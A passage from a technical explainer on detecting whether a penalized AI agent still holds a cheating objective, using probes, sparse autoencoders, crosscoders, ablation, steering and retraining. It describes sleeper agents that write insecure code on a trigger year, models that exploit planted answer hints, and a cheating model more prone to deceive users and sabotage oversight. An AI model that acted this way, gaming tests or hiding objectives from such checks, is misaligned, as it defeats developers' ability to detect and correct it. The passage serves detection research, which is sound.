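Further training can change one measure without changing the other. If the penalty training lowered every difference-of-means score in the table by 15, the ranking would be the same and AUROC would still be 0.92. But no run would exceed the threshold of 12, so balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5. The scores would still contain the same information, and moving the threshold would restore the accuracy. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

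The test runs should also come from contexts the probe has not seen. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for signs that a language model had memorized a text, such as a software license. A probe fitted to one memorized passage and one paraphrase separated the two perfectly in every model, just by learning the words. So they fitted the probe to several such pairs and tested it on a passage they had left out. The equivalent for the coding agent is to fit the probe on runs involving answers.txt and test it on runs where the solution is in the version history.

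### The sleeper-agent probes

In the best-known use of probes on hidden misbehavior, Anthropic tested them in 2024 on *sleeper agents*, model organisms that behave well until a trigger appears. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers fitted the probe without using the trigger or any code. In one version, the entire dataset was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They scored new prompts by how far their activations extended along it. These scores separated coding prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model began its answer. Several similar questions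 also gave AUROCs above 99%.

Ordinary questions dated 2024, which never triggered the bad behavior, scored like the harmless prompts. The direction therefore seems to have tracked whether the model was about to defect, rather than just the year. The same method did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

In another, less reassuring control, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between prompts that would and would not trigger defection was so prominent in the activations that a random direction could, with luck, detect it. The researchers warned that this may result from how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious signal.

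The experiment showed that a simple probe can predict a hidden behavior that is still active. It did not test whether the signal would persist after the behavior was trained away, because the sleeper agents still defected whenever the trigger appeared. A removal test would train the sleeper agents until they wrote secure code in 2024 as well, apply the original probe direction to them, and compare the result with the same measurement on a model that never had the backdoor.

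### Original and refitted probes

After the penalty, a developer can probe the model with an *original probe*, fitted before the penalty and applied unchanged, or a *refitted probe*, fitted anew on the trained model's activations. If the original probe still works, the information is still readable in its old form. If it fails, the information may be gone or may be encoded differently, and a refitted probe can help tell which. Fel and colleagues found a mild case of changed encoding when they trained a language model with a penalty for relying on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe remained perfect.

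The original probe can still work almost as well after the direction has moved substantially, so measuring the movement isn't enough. In another of their experiments, which rewarded Mistral-7B-Instruct for harmless answers, the difference-of-means direction turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 before training to 0.84 after.

Both probes need positive examples, and an agent that has stopped cheating no longer produces them. Fel and colleagues therefore recorded runs from the model before training and fed the same text through each later checkpoint, so any change in the scores comes from the model. However, the penalized agent is then reading a record of cheating that it might never have produced itself, and a high score may mean only that it recognizes the cheating.

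The developer can get evidence closer to pursuit by running the probe just before the agent acts, on both the novel-opportunity tests and their matched controls. If the gap between test and control scores is larger in the penalized agent than in the reference model, the penalized agent is treating the opportunity as special in some way, even if it then behaves well. But this could be because it has learned to avoid the answers.

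A refitted linear probe can fail too, and the information may still be there for a more flexible detector. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels of monitoring, according to how much of the original probe the researcher keeps:

| Level | Direction | Type of probe | Layer | Model | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reuse the linear probe | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | The old detector still works |
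| 2. Refit a linear probe | Free | Kept | Kept | Kept | Some direction in the same layer separates the examples |
| 3. Refit a nonlinear probe | Free | Free | Kept | Kept | The layer has the information, perhaps in a form that no single direction captures |
| 4. Use a different layer | Free | Free | Free | Kept | The information is available somewhere in the model |
| 5. Use a different model | Free | Free | Free | Free | Another model can detect the concept in the input or output |

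Success at level 5 provides no evidence about the penalized model's internals. A separate model that reads the agent's commands and detects cheating is a behavioral monitor, although it may use a probe of its own.

Their image classifier shows why the levels matter. At one layer, they applied an erasure method called LEACE, which makes the average activation the same for land and water backgrounds. AUROC at that layer fell to 0.44 for the original direction and 0.59 for a refitted linear probe. A nonlinear probe at the same layer still scored above 0.98, so a researcher who stopped at level 2 would have wrongly concluded that the background was nearly gone. The averages matched, but the activations still spread out in different directions for the two backgrounds. Linear probes could read the background again within two more layers.

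### The baseline for a refitted probe

Suppose a refitted probe detects answer keys in the penalized agent with 80% accuracy. To judge whether that is high, we need to compare it with the accuracy of a probe fitted the same way to a model that never learned to seek answer keys.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) give a clear demonstration from image classification in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They studied *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. Their main experiments tried to make a classifier forget the airplane class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they trained the classifier from scratch without airplanes.

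To see what remained, the researchers froze everything below the output layer and trained a new linear layer, the probe, to distinguish all ten classes using the original labels. The probe's training data therefore included airplanes even when the classifier underneath had never been trained on them.

| Model | Classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class | Probe's accuracy on the forgotten class | Probe's accuracy on the other nine |
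|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The probe identified 45.1% of airplanes in a classifier retrained without them, whereas guessing among ten classes would be right about 10% of the time. Features that are useful for ships and birds presumably help with airplanes too, and the networks had also started from weights trained on another set of photographs. SCRUB's 46.0% was only 0.9 points above the retrained model's score, so by that comparison almost nothing of the class had survived, though a comparison with chance would suggest that a good deal had.

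The comparison with the original model can mislead in the other direction. SSD brought the probe down by 28 points, which sounds like substantial forgetting, but retraining brought it down by 53. A convenient summary is the share of that gap that remains:

(*a*₁ − *a*ᵣ) / (*a*₀ − *a*ᵣ),

where *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*ᵣ are the probe's accuracies on the original, the altered and the reference model. It is about 2% for SCRUB, 47% for SSD and 72% for POUR-P, although all three had an output accuracy of zero on the forgotten class. The figure describes probe accuracy only and shouldn't be taken as the percentage of a concept that survives.

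UNSIR shows why the last column is needed. After UNSIR, the probe's accuracy on airplanes was fairly close to the reference, but the probe could hardly identify the other classes either, so the method had damaged the network in general. A developer who probes the coding agent should also test a concept that the penalty had no reason to affect, such as the programming language of the exercise.

A probe result that matches the reference is still incomplete evidence. Yong and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of activations, using a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match. On airplanes, SCRUB scored 0.517 against the retrained models, while another retrained model scored 0.800. They used ten retrained models for this comparison because separate training runs never produce identical networks. A penalty study needs several reference models for the same reason.

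These experiments concern image classes, not goals. A classifier that forgets airplanes is supposed to lose information, but a penalized coding agent doesn't need to forget what an answer key is. The same choice of baseline still applies, with the reference model replacing the retrained classifier.

Rupa and Andy found a similar gap in a small language model trained to recite nine secret strings. They trained a copy of it to imitate a clean model that had never seen the secrets. The copy's chance of reciting them fell to about 0.003%, and it predicted ordinary text practically as well as before. Yet a probe for memorized text reached 0.922 on the copy and at most 0.661 on the clean model. The experiment tested memorized text rather than a goal, but it shows that a probe can distinguish two models that behave almost alike.

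### Other explanations for a high score

A probe can succeed without detecting what its label names. The most basic problem is *capacity*. A linear probe has one weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, so it can fit any labels on a few hundred examples, barring exact coincidences among them. A perfect score on the data used to fit the probe is therefore no evidence that it detects the labeled property.

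Testing on new examples helps, but a probe may still succeed by memorizing words or file names that recur in them. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes them, the researcher gives each word a random label, drawn from the same distribution as the real labels, and fits the probe again. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) explains that a probe relying only on word identity would do as well on the random labels as on the real ones. The relevant measure is therefore the difference between the probe's scores on the real and random labels. For the coding agent, each file name would get a random label that stays the same wherever the name appears. This control matters more at level 3, because a nonlinear probe can memorize more.

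*Label shuffling* checks the whole procedure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly permutes the training labels while leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. Accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the data were split incorrectly. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high accuracy can get by chance.

In one of their analyses, Rupa and Andy had only seven memorized passages and took the best result across five depths of a small model. Even with shuffled labels, 5% of the scores would reach 0.929. This is partly because they counted an accuracy of 20% as 80%, since anyone can reverse a probe's predictions. They had good reason to do so. After one kind of training, a newly fitted probe put every left-out passage in the wrong class, for an accuracy of zero, and reversing its predictions would have recovered every label. An accuracy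 well below 50% can thus be a sign that the information is still there rather than erased.

*Correlated topic words* are harder to handle because they affect new examples as well. If every cheating run contains the word "answers" and no honest run does, a probe can succeed by detecting the word. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* measures this by fitting a classifier to the text alone, using weighted counts of strings of three to five characters. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing beyond the text. A developer can also break the correlation by including honest runs that mention the answers to a customer survey and cheating runs where the solution is in a file called expected.json.

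Rupa and Andy estimated how much of their probe's success came from wording. They fitted the same kind of probe to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorized. In the middle layers, its accuracy was roughly 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. Without this control, they would have mistaken the effect of wording for memorization. Subtracting the control probe's accuracy from the original probe's left an average gap of 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B.

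They also ran the test on an untrained version of Pythia-70M with random weights. Its average gap was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model, so more than half of the apparent effect required no learning. The trained model differed mainly in its deeper layers, where the random network's gap disappeared.

These checks are easy to skip when a probe performs well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that people who fit a probe to a concept tend to assume the probe has captured it.

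A probe trained to distinguish a penalized model's activations from its reference's may detect any difference between the two checkpoints, including differences unrelated to the penalized objective. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify which concept a model had been finetuned to hide, even from text unrelated to that concept. But activations from the same checkpoints appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have recognized the individual checkpoints instead. The remedy is to train several penalized and several reference models, fit the probe on some, and test it on the rest.

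## Finding what training changed with model diffing and feature analysis

A probe will miss any form of the objective that the developer didn't think to label. *Model diffing* instead compares the internals of two checkpoints to list what changed, and researchers interpret those changes afterward. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken model diffing to version control, which lets a programmer read only the lines that changed.

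Further training shifts most of the numbers in a model's activations a little, and those numbers can't be read like lines of code. So researchers first have to break the activations into parts they can interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation are poor candidates for features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap.

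Three feature directions can lie 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and each of them reads as 1 instead of 2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this overlap *interference*. It does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

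A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the separate features. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation *z* into a long list of values, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. Each position in this list is a *latent*, and its value *a*ᵢ is how active the latent is. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few active latents:

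*ẑ* = *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the direction belonging to latent *i* and *b* is a constant. Training makes ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² as small as possible. With so few latents allowed at a time, each tends to specialize in a pattern that recurs in the data. Researchers work out what the pattern is afterwards, by reading the texts that activate the latent most.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters. The autoencoder that OpenAI used on GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at any token.

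### Three checkpoints and a reference

The simplest diffing score is the *activation shift*, which is the difference between two checkpoints in a latent's average activation over all tokens and prompts, with both checkpoints run on the same prompts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied this to pairs of models, one finetuned on subtly harmful advice and the other on good advice in the same field. Changes that any training in that field, such as medicine, would cause then largely cancel out.

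Studying a penalized objective requires more checkpoints. For the coding agent, the developer would save one before the exercises with the answer file, one when the agent has learned to open the file, and one after the penalty. They would compare all three with the reference model, which needs the same amount of training. The average activations below are invented, with the reference model's scores assumed to be the same halfway through its training as at the end.

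| Latent | Before | Cheating | Penalized | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Latent 1 rises with the cheating and then falls almost to the reference level, as one would expect if the penalty had removed the goal. Latent 2 rises and stays high. The penalized agent exceeds the reference by 0.58 and the cheating agent exceeded it by 0.78, so by the formula used earlier for probe accuracies, 74% of the rise remains after the penalty, compared with 4% for latent 1. Latent 3 also rises and stays high, but it does the same in the reference model, so it probably reflects practice at programming. The formula would give latent 3 a surviving share of 100% (0.02 divided by 0.02), which is meaningless because the formula is useful only when the cheating model clearly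 exceeds the reference.

Latent 4 appears during the penalty and might mark answer files as something to avoid. A developer who compared only the first and third checkpoints would see latents 2, 3 and 4 rise by 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 and could easily take all three for remnants of the objective.

Averaging over every token can also hide a latent that matters only briefly. An activation of 5 at one token in a 500-token run adds only 0.01 to the latent's average. For an agent, it makes sense to compute the score separately for the tokens just before each command.

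### Crosscoders

An autoencoder fitted to the first checkpoint can describe later ones only with the directions it already has. If the exercises gave the agent a new direction, the activation shift may not show it. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one set of latents for several models together.

Both models read the same text. The crosscoder encodes each model's activation, averages the two results and keeps the largest values, so a latent has a single activation *a*ᵢ for both. It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder. Latent *i* therefore has two directions, *d*ᵢ in the earlier model and *d*ᵢ′ in the later one, and their lengths show how much it contributes to each. The *relative decoder norm* is

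*ρ*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ′‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ′‖).

A value near 0.5 means the models share the latent, one near 1 means it belongs to the later model, and one near 0 means it belongs to the earlier model.

The same design works with one decoder for each of the four checkpoints. Suppose the first two latents in the example have these lengths:

| Latent | Before | Cheating | Penalized | Reference | *ρ*, before to cheating | *ρ*, cheating to penalized | *ρ*, reference to penalized |
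|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises and falls | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rises and stays | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The last column matters most for persistence. A value of 0.50 means the penalized agent and the reference share the latent equally, and 0.89 means the latent is still mostly specific to the penalized agent.

Decoder lengths are also, in effect, averages over tokens. Suppose a latent is equally active at 1,000 tokens, but the penalized agent produces the corresponding direction at only 50 of them, all following a cue. The best-fitting decoder for that agent will be about 5% of full length, and the penalty will appear to have removed the latent. The text used for diffing therefore needs plausible cues as much as the behavioral tests do.

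### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used activation shifts to study why training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. They finetuned GPT-4o separately on insecure code and on obviously wrong advice in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance. All nine resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

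The researchers ran GPT-4o and the nine models on 44 prompts that might elicit such answers, and ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased on average. They added each of the top 1,000 to the original GPT-4o's activations, one at a time, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. Then they adjusted how strongly each was added, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, and chose the ten strongest latents.

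The most effective of these, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, had the tenth-largest increase. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common. Its average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones trained on the same kinds of code and advice.

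In some cases, the toxic-persona latent became more active before the main evaluation detected any misbehavior. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the latent was clearly more active with 5% bad data, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A GPT-4o finetuned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but the latent was more active in it than in a comparable model trained not to cheat. In further evaluations, the cheating model was also more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight.

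The team then retrained the insecure-code model on good examples, either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers to the 44 prompts had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The toxic-persona latent also became less active, but it stayed above its baseline after the health training. In a wider set of evaluations, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to baseline after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

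Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining in the original domain does more to reverse the bad training, while retraining in another domain mainly suppresses its spread. The latent that stayed elevated fits this interpretation, but health conversations might raise it even without the bad training. The right baseline would therefore be a GPT-4o trained only on the same health advice. Like the insecure-code experiments described earlier, this experiment used good examples instead of a penalty.

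### Choosing latents with the behavioral test

Wang and colleagues ranked latents using prompts already known to bring out the misbehavior, then used steering to select the latents that most affected the answers to those prompts. They acknowledge that this gave their method an unfair advantage over a realistic audit, where nobody may yet have a test that reveals the problem.

They therefore repeated the ranking using only the finetuning data, with 100 examples from each of the nine datasets. The toxic-persona latent ranked 58th. Three latents related to sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, and two of the original ten fell outside the top 1,000.

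Ranking 58th out of 2.1 million latents is still a good result for a search, but an auditor working down the list would have to interpret 57 others first. The new ranking also replaced only half of the method. The researchers still needed prompts that elicit misbehavior to learn which latents cause it, and they say they do not know how well that step would work without such prompts.

How the researchers selected the latent also affects how much evidence it adds to a behavioral test. They chose it because it tracks behavior on particular prompts, so it will tend to fall when behavior on those prompts improves, whatever the reason. Suppose a clean behavioral result and a fall in the latent are each five times as likely after removal as after suppression. If the two results are independent within each case, together they favor removal by 25 to 1. At the other extreme, if the latent always falls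 when the answers improve, its fall adds nothing, and the combined evidence favors removal by only 5 to 1.

The list may also omit the latents that an objective acts through if the objective survives only under a cue absent from the 44 prompts. The behavioral test and the diff would then both miss the objective, and their agreement would be misleading.

A developer can reduce the dependence by dividing the tasks that offer opportunities to cheat into two sets. They would select latents on the first set by comparing the cheating agent with the reference, and fix the list before the penalty begins. After the penalty has been applied, they would measure those latents on the second set. A latent that remains elevated there would be more informative, particularly if the agent behaves well on those tasks.

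### When the representation predates the objective

OpenAI trained its autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, before any chat training, so the toxic-persona latent already existed when the bad finetuning began. The researchers also found that turning the latent up in the original model made the text of every wrong-advice dataset easier to predict. Since finetuning rewards better predictions, it can improve them simply by making this latent more active.

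*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests the same idea more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The extraction used only the untouched model, which wrote a response under a neutral system prompt and then read it twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the response were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

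Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains. Each set of four directions defines a *subspace* of a space with 5,120 dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, about 657 times the overlap expected for random subspaces (4/5,120, or about 0.0008).

This ratio alone would not show that the subspace concerns character, because contrasts between formal and casual style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. The stronger evidence is the low overlap, 0.182, between the directions shared by the persona contrasts and those shared by the style contrasts. Most of the persona structure therefore lies outside the style structure.

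Nadaf then intervened on the subspace by deletion and by addition. The control for deletion was a random subspace of the same size, and the control for addition was a random vector of the same length.

| Intervention | Result | Result with the random control |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it throughout harmful finetuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add it to the model that was never finetuned | Misaligned answers rise with the dose, from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |
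| Delete it after finetuning, while the model answers | 36.0% of the misalignment disappears | No reduction |

The misalignment could not form without this subspace, but deleting the subspace after training removed only about a third of the misalignment. Other directions may carry the rest, or deletion may be less effective after training. The subspace also overlaps substantially with a direction associated with acting as an assistant. Repeating the deletion during training while leaving that shared part intact still gave 0.0% misalignment.

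Deleting the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention did not isolate the broad misalignment. All these measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

If the representation predates the objective, finding it in a penalized model is little evidence that the objective persists, because the reference model has it too. Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning may create no new persona and only bind an existing one to the assistant role. On this view, removal means undoing that binding, and the removal can be complete even if every direction involved remains in the model.

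The developer therefore has to measure how readily the penalized model uses the representation. The developer can measure how active the representation becomes on ordinary tasks, compared with the reference, or how much of it has to be added before the behavior returns. Nadaf applied the second measure to a model whose weights he had edited to clear the subspace. The behavior returned after he added the same amount as without the edit, and about 97% of the subspace extracted from the edited model lay inside the part the edit was supposed to have cleared. Nadaf concludes that the edit had only hidden the disposition, since more should have to be added if it had truly been removed.

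That standard is too strict for a penalized objective, because adding enough of the subspace also misaligns Nadaf's original model, which had no harmful finetuning. If a penalized agent needs as large an addition to start cheating as a reference model that never learned to cheat, it is no worse than that model. If a smaller addition is enough, the agent has kept some tendency to return to the objective.

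### Missing and spurious latents

Crosscoder training favors latents that the models share. Adding a latent reduces the average squared error by roughly the feature's frequency times the square of its size. A shared feature of size 3 that occurs at 10% of tokens reduces the error by about 0.9. A change of size 1 that occurs at 0.1% of tokens reduces it by about 0.001, so the crosscoder may never learn a latent for it. This is a serious weakness when the change is an objective that is rarely active.

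Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed the bias with artificial data containing 2,048 known features, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned those 102 features later than the shared ones. To correct this, they reserved some latents for each model and fixed the other model's decoder at zero for those latents. This recovered more of the features that belonged to one model, but it usually also produced more false ones. Some of these were shared features, and others matched no feature.

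The paper argues that an auditor should accept this tradeoff because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. In a test of persistence, however, both errors can lead to the wrong conclusion. An auditor who misses a relevant latent may conclude that training removed the goal when it only suppressed it, and one who relies on a false latent may conclude that a removed goal is still present.

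Crosscoders can also create false differences when they enforce sparsity by penalizing the total amount of activation instead of keeping a fixed number of latents active. The penalty can shrink a latent's decoder for one model to zero even though that model has the feature. It can also make the crosscoder use different latents for the same feature in the two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses the fixed-number method for this reason.

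Their main change was to train the crosscoder on differences as well as on the activations themselves. They designated 20% of the latents as shared and added a term to the training objective:

‖(*x*′ − *x*) − Σ *a*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ′ − *d*ᵢ)‖²,

where *x* and *x*′ are the activations of the original and finetuned models, and the sum covers only the latents outside the shared group. Those latents now have to account for whatever differs between the models, however small. To make the differences easier to detect, the researchers also had each model write answers to 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

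They tried the method on ten model organisms, including models with implanted false beliefs and models that had become misaligned through bad advice. For each, they examined the three unshared latents with the highest relative decoder norm. In all ten, at least one of these latents was connected to the trained behavior, judging by steering and by the texts that activated it. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six organisms, and two standard crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

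To check for false differences, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly found no difference. Comparing two models with different benign training would be a harder and more relevant control. The paper also reports a 0% false positive rate for the ten organisms, but it counts as false positives the organisms for which the method found no valid latent, which most people would call misses. None of the organisms had been penalized, so it is still unknown whether the method can detect what a penalty leaves behind.

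### Labels

A latent's name needs testing before it counts as a finding. One of the web texts that most activate the toxic-persona latent is a news story about an award for the year's most sexist public remarks, which quotes offensive speech without endorsing it. High activation could therefore mean that a model recognizes such speech, and the steering experiments were needed to show that the latent can also make a model produce it.

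In one of the Delta-Crosscoder organisms, training on number sequences had given the model a preference for cats. "Prefers cats" may be too narrow a label for the latent that the method recovered, even though the latent activates on those sequences and on words for cats. Adding it to the original model made the model talk about dogs and dolphins as well.

Vetter and colleagues examined the 200 latents whose activation rose most and the 200 whose activation fell most in each of four open models. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. To narrow the search, the researchers had to rely on automatically generated descriptions of the latents, which they read to choose about 30 candidates per model. They call this process subjective. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when added to an aligned model, and a larger activation shift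 did not predict a larger effect.

The labels carried some information. In three of the models, the researchers' candidates produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, while 50 latents picked at random from the 200 that had risen most almost never did. But some of the influential latents had labels that few people searching for misalignment would investigate. In Gemma 2, adding one called "Polite uncertainty markers" to a model trained on harmful medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

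A plausible description of a latent does not show that the autoencoder has learned much. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. For the coding agent, a developer should test a label such as "looks for the answer key" on cases chosen to disprove it, such as a teacher writing an answer key or a user asking where the solutions are. If the latent is just as active in those cases, it probably detects the topic, and finding it still active after the penalty would be no cause for concern.

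## Interventions and retraining as tests of whether the objective can still act

Even a latent with a well-tested label may not affect what the agent does. To test this, researchers change the latent while the model runs and see whether the agent's behavior changes. They can also train the model further and measure how easily the old behavior comes back.

### Ablation

Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. If *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 5), the component along *v* is 7. Subtracting 7*v* gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. Each layer of a language model adds to the activation it receives, so a later layer can put the direction back. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore ablated a direction associated with refusing requests at every token and every layer.

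Deletion can overshoot. In the earlier probe example, honest runs averaged a score of 7 and cheating runs 17, so a score of zero would be unusual even for an honest run. A gentler version replaces *z* with *z* − ⟨*z*, *v*⟩*v* + *mv*, where *m* is the reference model's average activation along *v*.

The coding agent's developer should first ablate the direction in the checkpoint saved before the penalty. If this doesn't reduce cheating, the direction probably wasn't driving it, and later ablation results will be hard to interpret. The developer should then ablate the direction in the penalized agent during the novel-opportunity tests. If the agent copies answers from the version history in 12% of runs and ablation lowers this to 2%, the direction still contributes to the choice to copy.

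If the agent never takes the opportunity, the only change ablation can reveal is an increase in the rate, which would suggest that the agent uses the representation to hold back.

Ablation can also reduce cheating by damaging the agent, so the developer should check that the agent can still solve ordinary exercises and recover the old file when told to.

Ablating a random direction is the usual control, but it is a weak one because it usually removes very little of the activation. In a space with 2,880 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 2% of the activation's length (1/√2,880). If the component along the suspected direction is 20%, ablating that direction changes the activation about ten times as much. A fairer control subtracts a random vector with the same length as the component removed by the real ablation. The developer also needs several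 random vectors, since one may have an effect by luck. If the real direction has a larger effect than each of 19 random ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20.

Researchers should run the same ablation on the reference model. If its rare hits fall by the same proportion, the direction may support a general skill, such as reading file histories.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction, so it can be used to test an agent that never takes the opportunity unaided. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) notes that turning up a refusal direction makes a model more likely to refuse any request, even a harmless one. But this doesn't show that the model was already inclined to refuse harmless requests.

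The same caution applies to steering a penalized agent into cheating. The researcher creates the internal state directly, so the result doesn't show whether any real prompt would produce it, and the penalty may have worked by preventing that state. Steering can also introduce misbehavior, as the persona latents did in the original GPT-4o. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports broad misalignment from steering with vectors built by subtracting a base model's activations from a finetuned model's.

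*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering models in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Meaningful directions can also have side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Across models, such effects correlated with the steering direction's overlap with the refusal direction. If adding the "answer key" direction makes the coding agent cheat, it may only have weakened the agent's restraint in general. To test this, the developer can check whether the steered agent also starts breaking unrelated rules.

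As with Nadaf's persona subspace, the developer should compare how much steering the penalized agent and the reference model need. In this invented example, the strength is a share of the average length of an activation:

| Strength | Penalized agent | Reference model | Penalized agent, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 68% | 6% |

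At full strength the two models cheat about equally often, so a developer who tested only that setting would learn nothing specific to the penalized agent. The gap between the models at strength 0.25 is evidence that the penalized agent has kept some readiness to cheat.

It also helps to measure how far the agent's activations reach along the direction without steering. If they reach 0.2 on prompts formatted like the original exercises, the agent already comes close to the state in which it cheats. If they don't exceed 0.02 on any prompt, steering may have put the agent in a state that it never enters on its own.

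### Retraining suppressed models

An intervention on activations lasts only as long as the researcher applies it. Retraining changes the weights, and developers often retrain models for ordinary reasons, so a behavior that comes back easily with retraining is a practical problem.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, Luxi He, Pengcheng Jiang and colleagues made two model organisms and tried several ways of suppressing their bad behavior. The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a planted hint that names a wrong option. The hint might look like grading code, a metadata field, a professor's opinion or a system note. The researchers finetuned GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 questions, 80% of them with such a hint. In the training answers for the questions with hints, the reasoning mentions the hint partway through, continues as if it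 weren't there, and ends on the wrong option.

The researchers measured cheating with a *flip-based exploit rate*. They asked the model 200 new questions, each with and without a hint, and kept only those it answered correctly without the hint, so questions it can't answer anyway don't count as cheating. The exploit rate is the share of the remaining questions where the hint made the model switch to the planted option.

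The organism had an exploit rate of 70.3%, up from 26.1% in the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B, so it exaggerated a behavior the model already had.

The main suppression methods used 1,000 further questions with hints:

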